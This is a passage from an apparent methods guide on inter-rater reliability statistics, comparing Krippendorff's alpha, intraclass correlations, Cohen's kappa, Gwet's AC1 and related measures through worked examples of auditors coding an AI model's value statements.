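With two auditors, unordered categories and no missing codes, alpha is almost the same as Scott's pi. Auditors A and B from the worked example for kappa disagreed on 15 of 100 answers, and their pi was 0.699. Their 200 codes included 95 yeses and 105 noes. Alpha's expected disagreement is the probability that two codes drawn from these 200 without replacement differ, which is 2 × 95 × 105 / (200 × 199) = 0.5013, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.5013 = 0.701.

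The general relation for two auditors and complete data is

alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / n

where n is the total number of codes, or twice the number of answers. The difference matters only in very small studies. In an example of Krippendorff's, two observers make a yes-or-no judgement about each of ten items and agree on six. Alpha is 0.095, while pi would be 0.048, though neither figure would encourage anyone to use the data. With more than two auditors, alpha for unordered codes approaches Fleiss' kappa in the same way as the number of codes grows.

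### How precise alpha is

Hayes and Krippendorff describe the sampling distribution of alpha as unknown, so they estimate it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the study's own data. For the newspaper study, their program drew 239 pairs of judgements at random, with replacement, from the original 239, calculated alpha, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81, around an ordinal alpha of 0.76. They also gave a probability of about 1% that the true alpha was below 0.70, and 95% that it was below 0.80, the minimum Krippendorff usually recommends.

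Those limits may be too close together. Hughes tested a bootstrap that Krippendorff recommended in 2016 and found that its intervals were generally far too narrow. In one case, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 74% of the time. Hughes's package instead resampled whole units with all their scores and kept expected disagreement at its original value.

For the five usable answers in the endorsement example, this second method gives an interval of 0.05 to 0.82 for nominal alpha and 0.82 to 0.97 for interval alpha. The second interval is narrow despite the small sample because the method holds expected disagreement at 4.18. About one resample in 13 contains neither answer 2 nor answer 5, the only ones with low scores. All the scores in such a resample are between 3 and 5, so a one-point mismatch is no longer small compared with the spread of scores. In a resample with answers 1 and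 4 twice each and answer 3 once, interval alpha would be 0.41 if expected disagreement were recalculated.

A year later, Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, found the same problem in simulations. With small samples, intervals that held expected disagreement fixed did well when alpha was low but very badly as it rose. Recalculating expected disagreement for each resample helped, but the intervals were still too narrow because small resamples contain so many duplicates. Hughes now recommends a jackknife, which recalculates alpha with one unit left out at a time and estimates its uncertainty from how much the results vary.

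Leaving out one answer at a time is worthwhile because it shows how much alpha depends on each answer. In Krippendorff's 12-unit dataset, the four observers gave one unit four different codes. Without that unit, nominal alpha rises from 0.74 to 0.86. Both values are well within the original interval of 0.46 to 1.00.

### When every auditor uses one code for everything

If two auditors mark all 50 answers as containing a hedge, observed disagreement is 0. Expected disagreement is also 0, because any two codes drawn at random will both be yes. Alpha is then 1 − 0/0, which is undefined. Reporting it as 1 would be wrong, because the codes would be the same whether the auditors recognised the hedge every time or said yes without reading.

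A single disagreement changes the result abruptly. If one auditor says no to one answer, the pair agrees on 49 of 50 answers, or 98%, and the codes total 99 yeses and one no. Observed disagreement is 1/50 = 0.02 and expected disagreement is 2 × 99 × 1 / (100 × 99) = 0.02, so alpha is exactly 0.

An audit in this position can report the counts and state that alpha is undefined, but it is better to include some test answers that lack the hedge. Artstein and Poesio pass on Krippendorff's advice that each code should occur often enough in the reliability sample to produce at least five agreements by chance.

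### The dispute over alpha's chance model

Hayes and Krippendorff propose alpha as the standard measure for coded data. One of their reasons for rejecting kappa is that it is limited to two observers and unordered codes. This is true of Cohen's original version, but Conger's kappa allows more observers and weighted kappa allows ordered codes. Alpha's ability to handle missing codes is a more practical advantage.

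Their main objection is to kappa's zero point. They think a reliability measure should be zero when the codes have no relation to the units, regardless of who assigned the codes. Alpha meets this condition by pooling all the observers' codes, which treats the observers as interchangeable. Kappa's zero point depends on how often each observer uses each code, so kappa partly discounts systematic differences between observers.

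Critics have also attacked the idea of chance behind alpha. Zhao, Liu and Deng analysed 22 reliability measures in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*. According to *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, a later paper on the critics' side, they found that every measure made unrealistic assumptions about how coders behave, and that alpha made the most. Krippendorff replied that most of their discoveries came from "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". In *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024), Zhao and 34 co-authors argue that kappa and alpha assume "intentional and maximal random coding" and report that both predict true reliability poorly.

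Like AgreeStat's objection to kappa, this criticism is much weaker if alpha is read only as a comparison with a baseline. Menzner and Leidner warn that the word "chance" can hide the fact that the baseline is modeled, not observed.

A separate objection is that alpha hides auditor bias because it treats auditors as interchangeable. In this invented example, each pair of auditors judges 100 answers yes or no and disagrees on 20.

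| | Both say yes | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does | Rates found | Alpha | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair C | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% and 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pair D | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60% and 40% | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The two pairs have identical coincidence matrices, so they have the same alpha. But either auditor in Pair C would publish a yes rate of 50%, while one auditor in Pair D would publish 60% and the other 40%. All 20 of Pair D's disagreements lower alpha, but alpha doesn't show that they all run in one direction and that a clearer rule about when to say yes might remove most of them.

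Kappa is hardly better for detecting the bias, since it is slightly higher for the biased pair. Artstein and Poesio give a reason why this may be more sensible than it looks. If an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both recommend a share, their advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two optimists. On this view, kappa helps indicate how far to trust the codes on which the auditors agree. They still recommend alpha or pi for measuring reliability, particularly when one coder will handle most of the material and two or more will code only a test sample, as is likely in many audits of value statements.

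The choice between the two chance models also matters less as a team adds auditors. In a study with 18 coders, Poesio and Artstein compared alpha with a version that kept each coder's own marginals, and the values never differed beyond the third decimal place. But for a fixed number of scores, adding auditors may make alpha too low, although Hayes and Krippendorff say that the number of observers doesn't affect it. In simulations with 64 scores, Hughes found that alpha was too low by at most about 10% with 16 units and four coders, and by as much as 30% with four units and 16 coders. A team with a fixed budget should therefore usually code more answers before adding auditors.

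Neither coefficient can replace the marginals. Pair D's problem is obvious from the rates of 60% and 40%, and reporting those rates takes less space than explaining alpha.

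## What does the intraclass correlation show when auditors give scores?

Auditors sometimes score answers instead of sorting them into codes, for example by rating from 1 to 7 how strongly a model endorses a value, much as Mythos 5.1 rated its own sentiment. A common statistic for such scores is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

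ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + error variance)

The ICC has several forms, which differ mainly in what they count as error. In a two-way layout, every auditor scores every answer, and the variance in scores has three parts. Answer variance arises because some answers express stronger endorsement than others. Auditor variance arises because some auditors generally score higher than others. Residual variance is the rest, which includes scoring mistakes and cases where an auditor scores a particular answer higher or lower than their usual leniency would predict.

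### Consistency and absolute agreement

Suppose auditor A scores five answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and auditor B scores each answer one point higher. Each auditor's scores have a variance of 2.5. Because the gap between the auditors is the same for every answer, the answer variance is also 2.5 and the residual variance is 0. The auditors' averages, 4 and 5, have a variance of 0.5.

The consistency ICC leaves out the auditor variance, so it is 2.5 / 2.5 = 1.00. The absolute-agreement ICC includes that variance as error, so it is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5) = 0.83.

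The right choice depends on how the audit uses the scores. If it publishes an average endorsement score or compares scores with a fixed threshold, B's extra point changes the result, so absolute agreement is the appropriate measure. If it only tests whether answers about honesty score higher than answers about autonomy, and both auditors score everything, the extra point cancels out. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark draw the same distinction between absolute and relative uses of scores in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*.

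Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, report that the methodologist J. J. Bartko thought consistency was never an appropriate kind of reliability for raters. They disagreed, because if the same judges score everything and a researcher correlates the scores with something else, the judges' leniency doesn't affect the correlation. Their argument is good for some analyses, but it doesn't apply to an audit whose main result is an average.

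The consistency ICC is still stricter than an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If A scores three answers 3, 4 and 5 and B scores them 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1.00, but the consistency ICC is 0.80 because B spreads the scores more widely.

### One-way or two-way, random or fixed

Shrout and Fleiss showed how much the form matters with four judges' scores for six targets. The judges differed greatly in leniency. Their averages, which AgreeStat gives in *Intraclass Correlation*, ranged from 2.5 to 7.67. The mean squares from an analysis of variance were 11.24 between targets, 32.49 between judges and 1.02 for the residual. With four judges and six targets, the variances are:

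- targets: (11.24 − 1.02) / 4 = 2.56
- judges: (32.49 − 1.02) / 6 = 5.24
- residual: 1.02

The same 24 scores give six ICCs, from 0.17 to 0.91.

| Form | Names for one auditor's scores | Counted as error | One auditor | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | ICC(1,1) or ICC(1) | All variation within an answer | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | ICC(2,1) or ICC(A,1) | Auditor and residual variance | 0.29 | 0.62 |
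| Two-way, consistency | ICC(3,1) or ICC(C,1) | Residual variance | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The one-way form is for audits in which no auditor scores more than one answer. A high score might come from a lenient auditor or from a generous reading of that one answer, and the data can't distinguish the two, so consistency and absolute agreement are the same. Using the one-way form on two-way data tends to give too low a figure.

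Auditors can also be treated as random, meaning a sample of the people who might have done the job, or as fixed, meaning the only ones of interest. Shrout and Fleiss paired random judges with absolute agreement and fixed judges with consistency. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, separated the two choices, and *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (2016) lists ten forms of the coefficient. For one auditor's scores, the arithmetic is the same whether auditors are random or fixed, but the result generalizes to other auditors only if auditors are treated as random.

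ten Hove and colleagues argue that raters are seldom, if ever, truly fixed, because even a stable team could have had other members. This seems right for audits of value statements, since a codebook is meant to work for people outside the original team. They add that a convenience sample of raters is still a sample, though it may be a poor guide to raters in general.

Recent studies of language models as judges use several of these forms, so a value such as "ICC = 0.71" is ambiguous unless the form is named. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calculates absolute agreement for both single and averaged scores, while *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) uses consistency. *Metric Match* (2026) compares one person with one model and uses ICC(3,k), the consistency of their averaged scores. That form ignores any difference in leniency between the two, and because it applies to their average,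 it is generous if the model will score answers alone.

### When auditors score only some of the answers

Large audits often divide the work, for example by sending each answer to two of six auditors, which makes the design an incomplete two-way design. Differences in leniency then no longer cancel out in comparisons between answers, because one answer may go to two strict auditors and another to two lenient ones. The consistency ICC for such a design must therefore count part of the auditor variance as error. That part grows as answers share fewer auditors, and when they share none, the consistency ICC equals the absolute-agreement ICC.

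Standard software assumes that every auditor scored every answer. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) reports simulations in which the traditional analysis of variance underestimated single-score consistency when scores were missing by design, because it couldn't separate auditor variance from residual variance. The paper recommends fitting a random-effects model by maximum likelihood and provides code.

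Their demonstration uses 29 student clinicians, each assessed by two raters from a pool of six. For one rater's scores, absolute agreement was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.90, and consistency was 0.82. For the mean of two raters, absolute agreement is 0.83. The program also gives 0.94 for the mean of six raters, although no clinician had more than two, and a hurried reader could easily copy that figure by mistake.

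Even with six raters, the estimate of the rater variance was rough, at 1.09 with an interval from −0.55 to 2.73. An audit with two auditors must estimate this variance from a single difference in leniency, so its absolute-agreement ICC may change considerably with another pair.

### Why similar answers lower the ICC

Suppose A's scores for the five answers are 4, 4, 5, 5 and 4, and B again scores each one point higher. The auditor variance is still 0.5 and the residual variance is still 0, but the answer variance falls from 2.5 to 0.3. Consistency remains 1.00, but absolute agreement falls from 0.83 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.38, even though the auditors disagree by as much as before.

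Statisticians call this range restriction. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined it in grant review after another study had found zero reliability among reviewers of top-quality proposals. Using proposals of every quality submitted to the National Institutes of Health and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, they showed that restricting the analysis to a narrow range of quality would probably produce a reliability estimate of zero in many scenarios, even if reviewers did not generally fail to agree.

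Value statements are especially prone to this problem. A model trained to give a steady account of itself may endorse honesty about equally strongly in every interview, which leaves little variance in its answers for the ICC to measure. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, notes that a model given the same personality questionnaire repeatedly returns broadly the same profile. Its individual answers can still vary. Contreras put each of 300 items to 25 models 30 times, and no item drew the same response from a model every time.

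If both auditors give every answer the same score, such as 5, all the variances are 0 and the ICC is 0/0, which is undefined, even though the auditors agree completely. If there are 50 answers and auditor A gives one of them a 4 instead, the ICC is 0. If A gives every answer a 5 and B gives every answer a 6, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0 and the consistency ICC is undefined.

A low ICC under range restriction is still informative. In the example with 0.38, the auditors' difference in leniency is large compared with the differences between answers, so a single score from an unknown auditor is a poor guide to which answers endorse the value more strongly. This is a problem for auditors who want to rank the answers. Those who only want to report that the model scores around 5 on everything need to know the size of the error in points, which the ICC doesn't give.

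A team can also raise the ICC by choosing more varied material. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that researchers could improve the ICC by selecting participants with larger differences in age. An audit could do the same by adding a second model. If A scores five of the second model's answers 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and B again adds a point, the ICC for all ten answers is 0.85. The scores separate the two models well, but they separate each model's own answers no better than before. An audit that pools models should therefore also report an ICC for each model.

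ten Hove and colleagues recommend publishing the variances along with the ICC. Here they would show at once that only the answer variance had changed. They also suggest that the standard error of measurement may be more useful when scores have an absolute meaning. This is the square root of the error variance, and it is 0.71 points in both of the five-answer examples.

### Averaging several auditors

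Averaging makes scores more reliable because the auditors' errors partly cancel. If one auditor's scores have an ICC of 0.50, the answer variance and the error variance are equal, say 1 each. The mean of three auditors has the same answer variance but only a third of the error variance, so its ICC is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result for any number of auditors, k:

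ICC of the mean = k × ICC of one auditor / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC of one auditor)

An audit can report 0.75 only if the score it uses for each answer is the mean of three auditors' scores. If three auditors score a test sample and one of them scores everything else, the figure for the rest is 0.50. Some audits combine averaged and single scores. If four auditors score 20% of the answers and one auditor scores each of the others, the formula uses the harmonic mean number of auditors per answer, which is 1.18, and the absolute-agreement ICC rises only from 0.50 to 0.54.

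Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The researcher correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the mean rating, but then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30 (about 0.23, working backwards through the formula). Shrout and Fleiss advise reporting both figures in such cases.

Large panels still produce very high ICCs for their mean scores. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an ICC(2,k) of 0.996 for nine people who rated chatbot responses. The formula implies about 0.965 for one person, so the panel did agree closely. But nine auditors with a single-score ICC of 0.50 could report 0.90 for their mean, and readers who saw only the 0.90 might think each auditor was reliable individually.

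A team can also use the formula to plan how many auditors should score each answer. Raising the ICC from 0.50 to 0.80 takes four auditors. Shrout and Fleiss recommend planning from the lower confidence limit of the pilot estimate. If that limit were 0.35, the team would need eight.

The calculation assumes that auditors score the same answer independently, so it doesn't apply to scores they settled in discussion or to ratings of different answers from the same model. The figures from Contreras illustrate the second case. People who rated individual responses reached ICCs of 0.18 to 0.43, and each model's overall score combined a median of 37 ratings. If 0.18 is the ICC for one rater, the formula would give 0.89 for the mean of 37. The measured reliability of the overall scores was only 0.31 to 0.62, because the ratings covered different responses and reliability now meant how well the scores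 distinguished between models.

### Weighted kappa, and what to report beside the ICC

Quadratic-weighted kappa is closely related to the ICC. For two auditors, de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, write it as

kappa = 2 × covariance / (A's variance + B's variance + n/(n − 1) × (difference in means)²)

where n is the number of answers and the covariance measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Without the last term in the denominator, this is the consistency ICC. The last term penalises a difference in leniency, so quadratic-weighted kappa behaves like the absolute-agreement ICC, and the two converge as the number of answers grows. For the scores from 2 to 6, kappa is 5 / (5 + 1.25) = 0.80, while the ICC is 0.83. If the same five pairs of scores occurred 100 times each, both would be 0.80.

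Weighted kappa is never higher than the consistency ICC, which is never higher than the Pearson correlation. For two observers who rated a teacher on 35 items, de Raadt and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, an ICC of 0.81 and a Pearson correlation of 0.83. Blackman and Koval (1993) show that the unweighted statistics Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa can also be interpreted as intraclass correlations, under different models.

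Changing to kappa or alpha therefore doesn't avoid range restriction. The table compares the two sets of five answers, and B scores every answer one point higher than A.

| | A scores 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | A scores 4, 4, 5, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, one auditor | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval distance | 0.80 | 0.08 |
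| Mean absolute difference | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| Scores within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute difference if B's scores were shuffled | 1.8 points | 1.0 point |

Alpha falls furthest because, unlike kappa, it does not account for the auditors' difference in leniency. The one-way ICC, which would be the wrong form here, falls almost as far, to 0.09.

An audit should report the mean absolute difference and the share of scores within one point alongside the ICC. Both are easy to understand and show that the auditors disagree by the same amount in the two examples. Some studies of model judges already report error in points. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), for instance, converts automated scores to the human raters' five-point scale and calculates the mean absolute error.

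These measures can't replace the ICC, because they suggest close agreement whenever scores cluster. Two auditors who used only 4 and 5 would always be within one point of each other, even if they never read the answers. In the second example, the consistency ICC shows that the auditors ranked the answers identically, but the mean absolute difference doesn't, because it would still be 1.0 if B's scores were shuffled. The auditors' average scores, 4.4 and 5.4, show that the whole disagreement is a difference in leniency, which clearer descriptions of the scale points might remove.

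## Why can kappa be near zero when auditors agree on almost every statement?

Kappa is near zero when two auditors agree about as often as they would by chance, and chance agreement is high when both auditors give most statements the same code.

In the worked example for kappa, auditors A and B disagreed on 15 of 100 answers. Suppose they now code a very common hedge and again disagree on 15 answers, with the disagreements split the same way.

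| | Both say yes | Only A does | Only B does | Neither does | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly used code | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Common hedge | 84 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

For the hedge, A says yes to 94 answers and B to 89. Expected agreement is 0.94 × 0.89 + 0.06 × 0.11 = 0.8432, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.8432) / (1 − 0.8432) = 0.04. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.04.

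Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to this result in 1990 as one of two paradoxes of kappa. The other concerns auditor bias.

### The prevalence paradox

In the lopsided table, kappa depends almost entirely on a few answers. A found no hedge in six answers and B found none in 11, but only one answer was in both groups. If both had coded no for four of the answers they both coded yes, observed agreement would still be 0.85, but kappa would be 0.32. The actual estimate is also imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.26, although the study has as many answers as the balanced one.

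Kappa can still be high when one code dominates. In the study by Kowalska and colleagues, two examiners decided whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding, and passed about nine in ten. For the right eyes, they both passed 51, both failed six and disagreed on one, which gave the kappa of 0.91 mentioned earlier. For the left eyes, they both passed 52, both failed one and disagreed on seven. Observed agreement was still 88%, but kappa was only 0.18.

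Kowalska and colleagues then rebalanced the left-eye data so that the examiners both passed 27 eyes and both failed 26, with the same seven disagreements. Kappa rose to 0.77 because the disagreements were now few relative to the shared failures, which had increased from one to 26.

### The auditor bias paradox

The other paradox, noted in the comparison with Scott's pi, is that kappa can be higher for auditors who use a code at very different rates. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) illustrate it in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* with two tables, presented here as the work of two pairs of auditors.

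| | Both say yes | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does | Rates found | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair E | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% and 70% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Pair F | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.26 |

Pair F's kappa is double Pair E's because Pair F's expected agreement is lower (0.46, compared with 0.54), even though one auditor in Pair F finds the code twice as often as the other.

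Bias isn't the only difference between the pairs, because Pair F also used yes and no more evenly overall. Two indices proposed by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin in 1993 separate the effects. The prevalence index is the share of answers both auditors coded yes minus the share both coded no. The bias index is the difference between the auditors' yes rates. With observed agreement, they determine kappa completely:

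kappa = (2 × observed agreement − 1 − prevalence index² + bias index²) / (1 − prevalence index² + bias index²)

This formula shows both paradoxes. When observed agreement is fixed below 100%, a larger prevalence index lowers kappa and a larger bias index raises it. For Pair E, the prevalence index is 0.30 and the bias index is −0.10, so kappa is (0.20 − 0.09 + 0.01) / (1 − 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.13. For Pair F, the indices are −0.10 and 0.30, so kappa is 0.26.

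If each pair's disagreements were split evenly, the bias indices would be zero and the kappas would be 0.12 and 0.19. So a little over half of the gap between the pairs' kappas comes from how evenly they used the codes, and the rest comes from bias.

Setting both indices to zero gives the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which equals twice the observed agreement minus one. It is 0.70 for both tables with 85% agreement and 0.20 for Pairs E and F. PABAK assumes that chance agreement is always 0.5, as if each auditor were tossing a fair coin, so it rescales observed agreement without adding information. Kowalska and colleagues, whose left-eye data have a PABAK of 0.77, treat it as an aid to interpreting kappa, not a replacement for it.

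### Equally skilled auditors, different kappas

Auditors' kappa depends on how common a code is, even if their skill stays the same. Suppose two auditors each recognise a hedge in 90% of the answers that contain one (their sensitivity) and correctly find none in 90% of the answers without one (their specificity). Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

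On any answer, both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They therefore agree on 82% of answers, however common the hedge is. If p is the share of answers that really contain it, each auditor says yes to a share m = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. Expected agreement is m² + (1 − m)², and putting both figures into the kappa formula gives

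kappa = p(1 − p) / (0.1406 + p(1 − p))

This is a special case of a formula that Bland gives in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* for observers who are right with probability q. The constant is q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)², which is 0.1406 when q is 0.9. Kappa is then highest, at 0.64, when half the answers contain the hedge.

The table uses the rates of the three hedges in the Mythos 5.1 interviews as if they were true rates.

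| True rate of the hedge | Rate each auditor finds | Observed agreement | Kappa | Share of "no" codes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.6% | 63.3% | 0.82 | 0.61 | 82% |
| 89.8% | 81.8% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 51% |
| 93.9% | 85.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 37% |

Judged by kappa, the same auditors would look about half as reliable when coding the suspicion about training, the most common hedge, as when coding the uncertainty about consciousness. A reader who saw only the kappas might blame the codebook's definition of the training hedge, even though both hedges are equally easy to recognise in this example.

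But the last column shows that the fall in kappa isn't just an artefact. When 93.9% of answers contain the hedge, the one-tenth of them that an auditor miscodes as lacking it outnumber the answers correctly coded as lacking it, even though the auditor catches nine-tenths of those. Anyone who used these codes to study answers without the hedge would mostly be reading answers that contain it.

*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, a 1988 article, relates kappa to another practical consequence, which is how much coding errors weaken an odds ratio (the odds of something in one group divided by its odds in another). Suppose the hedge truly appears in 96% of answers about consciousness and 90% of answers about deprecation. The odds are 24 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the odds ratio is 2.7. Our auditors would find rates of 86.8% and 82%, which would shrink the ratio to 1.4. For a less common hedge with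 true rates of 75% and 53%, the odds ratio is also 2.7, but the same auditors' errors would reduce it only to 2.1.

Real auditors may be more accurate than these. An auditor with 90% sensitivity and specificity can't report a rate above 90%, so Anthropic's 93.9% can't have come from one. But even if the auditors were right about 98% of answers of each kind, kappa would still fall from 0.91 for the least common of the three hedges to 0.73 for the most common.

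Their errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, a problem the 1988 article warns about. Both auditors might miss the same oddly worded hedges, which would raise their agreement without making either more accurate, so a published kappa can't be used to calculate how skilled the auditors are.

### How AC1 defines chance

Gwet's AC1 is the best-known attempt to avoid the prevalence paradox. In *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement*, Gwet (2002) argues that two raters agree by chance only when at least one of them classifies a case at random. A random choice between two codes matches the other rater's code half the time, so chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. Kappa's expected agreement for the common hedge is 0.84, well above that limit.

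Gwet estimates chance agreement in two steps. The data don't show which answers an auditor coded at random, so Gwet approximates their share from how evenly the auditors used the codes. If r is the average of their yes rates, the estimate is 4r(1 − r), which is 1 when half the codes are yes and approaches 0 as either code takes over. Half of those answers should produce agreement, so

expected agreement for AC1 = 2r(1 − r)

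For the common hedge, r is 0.915. The estimated share of random coding is 0.31 and expected agreement is 0.16, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or 0.82. For the evenly used code, AC1 is 0.70, almost the same as kappa.

The assumption about guessing may not fit an audit of value statements. An auditor who has just found the same hedge in nine out of ten answers, and is unsure about the next, would probably guess yes instead of choosing yes or no with equal probability. Two auditors with that habit would agree on their guesses far more than half the time.

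### The dispute over AC1

AC1 has become popular since 2013. That year, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, applied kappa and AC1 to diagnoses of personality disorders in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*. Citations of a 2008 paper in which Gwet described the method in more detail rose from three in 2010 to 160 in 2021.

Supporters of AC1 value its stability. If A and B had both coded as no one of the 84 answers they both coded as yes, kappa would have risen from 0.04 to 0.13, while AC1 would have stayed at 0.82. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues, who found that AC1 often varied less between samples than several versions of kappa and recommend it for small studies with lopsided codes.

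In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) go further and suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. They had three evaluators judge 57 clinical trials. All three agreed on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities in 48 cases (84%), but kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues regard the low kappa as an instance of the paradox.

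The evaluators' counts suggest that the low kappa was justified. One evaluator never chose "community", while the other two chose it for four and six trials. Those ten codes were spread over the nine trials on which the three disagreed, so the two evaluators who used the code can have matched on only one trial. The evaluators largely agreed that most trials randomised individuals, but they hardly agreed on which trials were exceptions.

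The same evaluators also classified each trial's design, with a kappa of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.78. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the usual one. A reader who saw only the AC1 would have had no reason to suspect this.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, argue that AC1 measures something different from kappa. They note that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2r(1 − r), is also how often two auditors would disagree if they coded independently at the same rate. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. Expected disagreement falls as one code becomes dominant, so AC1 rises where kappa falls. For the equally skilled auditors in the previous example, AC1 would rise from 0.66 for the least common hedge to 0.76 for the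 most common.

AC1 can therefore be high even when the codes are unrelated to the answers. Two auditors who each said yes to a random 93.9% of answers would agree on about 89% of them. Their kappa would be 0, but their PABAK would be 0.77 and their AC1 0.87. Vach and Gerke give a worse case, in which two raters each say yes to 90 of 100 cases but never agree on a no. This is the least agreement possible at those rates, yet AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

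An example from Bland's textbook shows how this could mislead someone choosing between auditors. Observer A says yes to 20 of 100 cases. Observer B also says yes to 20, and 10 of those are the same as A's. Observer C says no to all 100. B and C each agree with A on 80% of cases.

| | Observed agreement with A | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer B, who matches half of A's yeses | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
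| Observer C, who always says no | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

AC1 is higher for the auditor who never uses the code than for the one who finds half of A's cases. This is the best argument for using kappa when one answer is much more common than the others. A low kappa correctly shows that the auditors are not distinguishing the rare answers, even if they agree about nearly everything else.

Gwet would presumably reply that C is not guessing, since someone who always says no is perfectly predictable. That view of chance is coherent but strange for an audit, where we need to know whether the auditors can recognise a statement.

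Vach and Gerke also reject the argument that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet compared both with a "true" value defined within the framework used to derive AC1, so they think it unsurprising that AC1 came closer. They accept that AC1 might have a separate role, but they object to pressing researchers to replace kappa with it, calling this "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

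Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B, partly because it also stays high on lopsided tables. B is 0.84 for the common hedge. But it has the same weakness as AC1, since the auditors who said yes to a random 93.9% of answers would score 0.88.

Because the coefficients measure different things, Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the main one in advance and report at least one other. For a common hedge, a team that chose after seeing its results could report 0.04, 0.70 or 0.82.

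### Positive and negative agreement

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own solution was to stop asking for a single number. Positive agreement measures how well auditors agree on the presence of a code, and negative agreement measures how well they agree on its absence:

positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + disagreements)

negative agreement = 2 × both no / (2 × both no + disagreements)

For the common hedge, positive agreement is 168/183 = 0.92, meaning that when one auditor finds the hedge, the other also finds it 92% of the time. Negative agreement is only 2/17 = 0.12, so when one auditor finds no hedge, the other agrees 12% of the time. Neither kappa nor AC1 alone shows this contrast.

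de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, prefer these measures for doctors, who want to know how likely a colleague is to reach the same diagnosis. They argue that kappa is a relative measure. It compares disagreement with the variety in the sample, much as the intraclass correlation does with scores, so it falls when most patients are alike.

De Vet and colleagues base their example on a study in which rheumatologists looked for joint damage in pairs of X-rays from 46 patients. They made up tables to match the study's published results. The doctors agreed on 83% of patients whether or not they knew which X-ray came first, but they found worsening damage much more often when they knew the order.

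| | Rate of worsening found | Kappa | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order known | 80% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Order unknown | 37% | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Kappa is higher for the second method. Measured separately, agreement about worsening was higher when the doctors knew the order, and agreement about its absence was higher when they didn't. The choice of method therefore depends on which mistake matters more.

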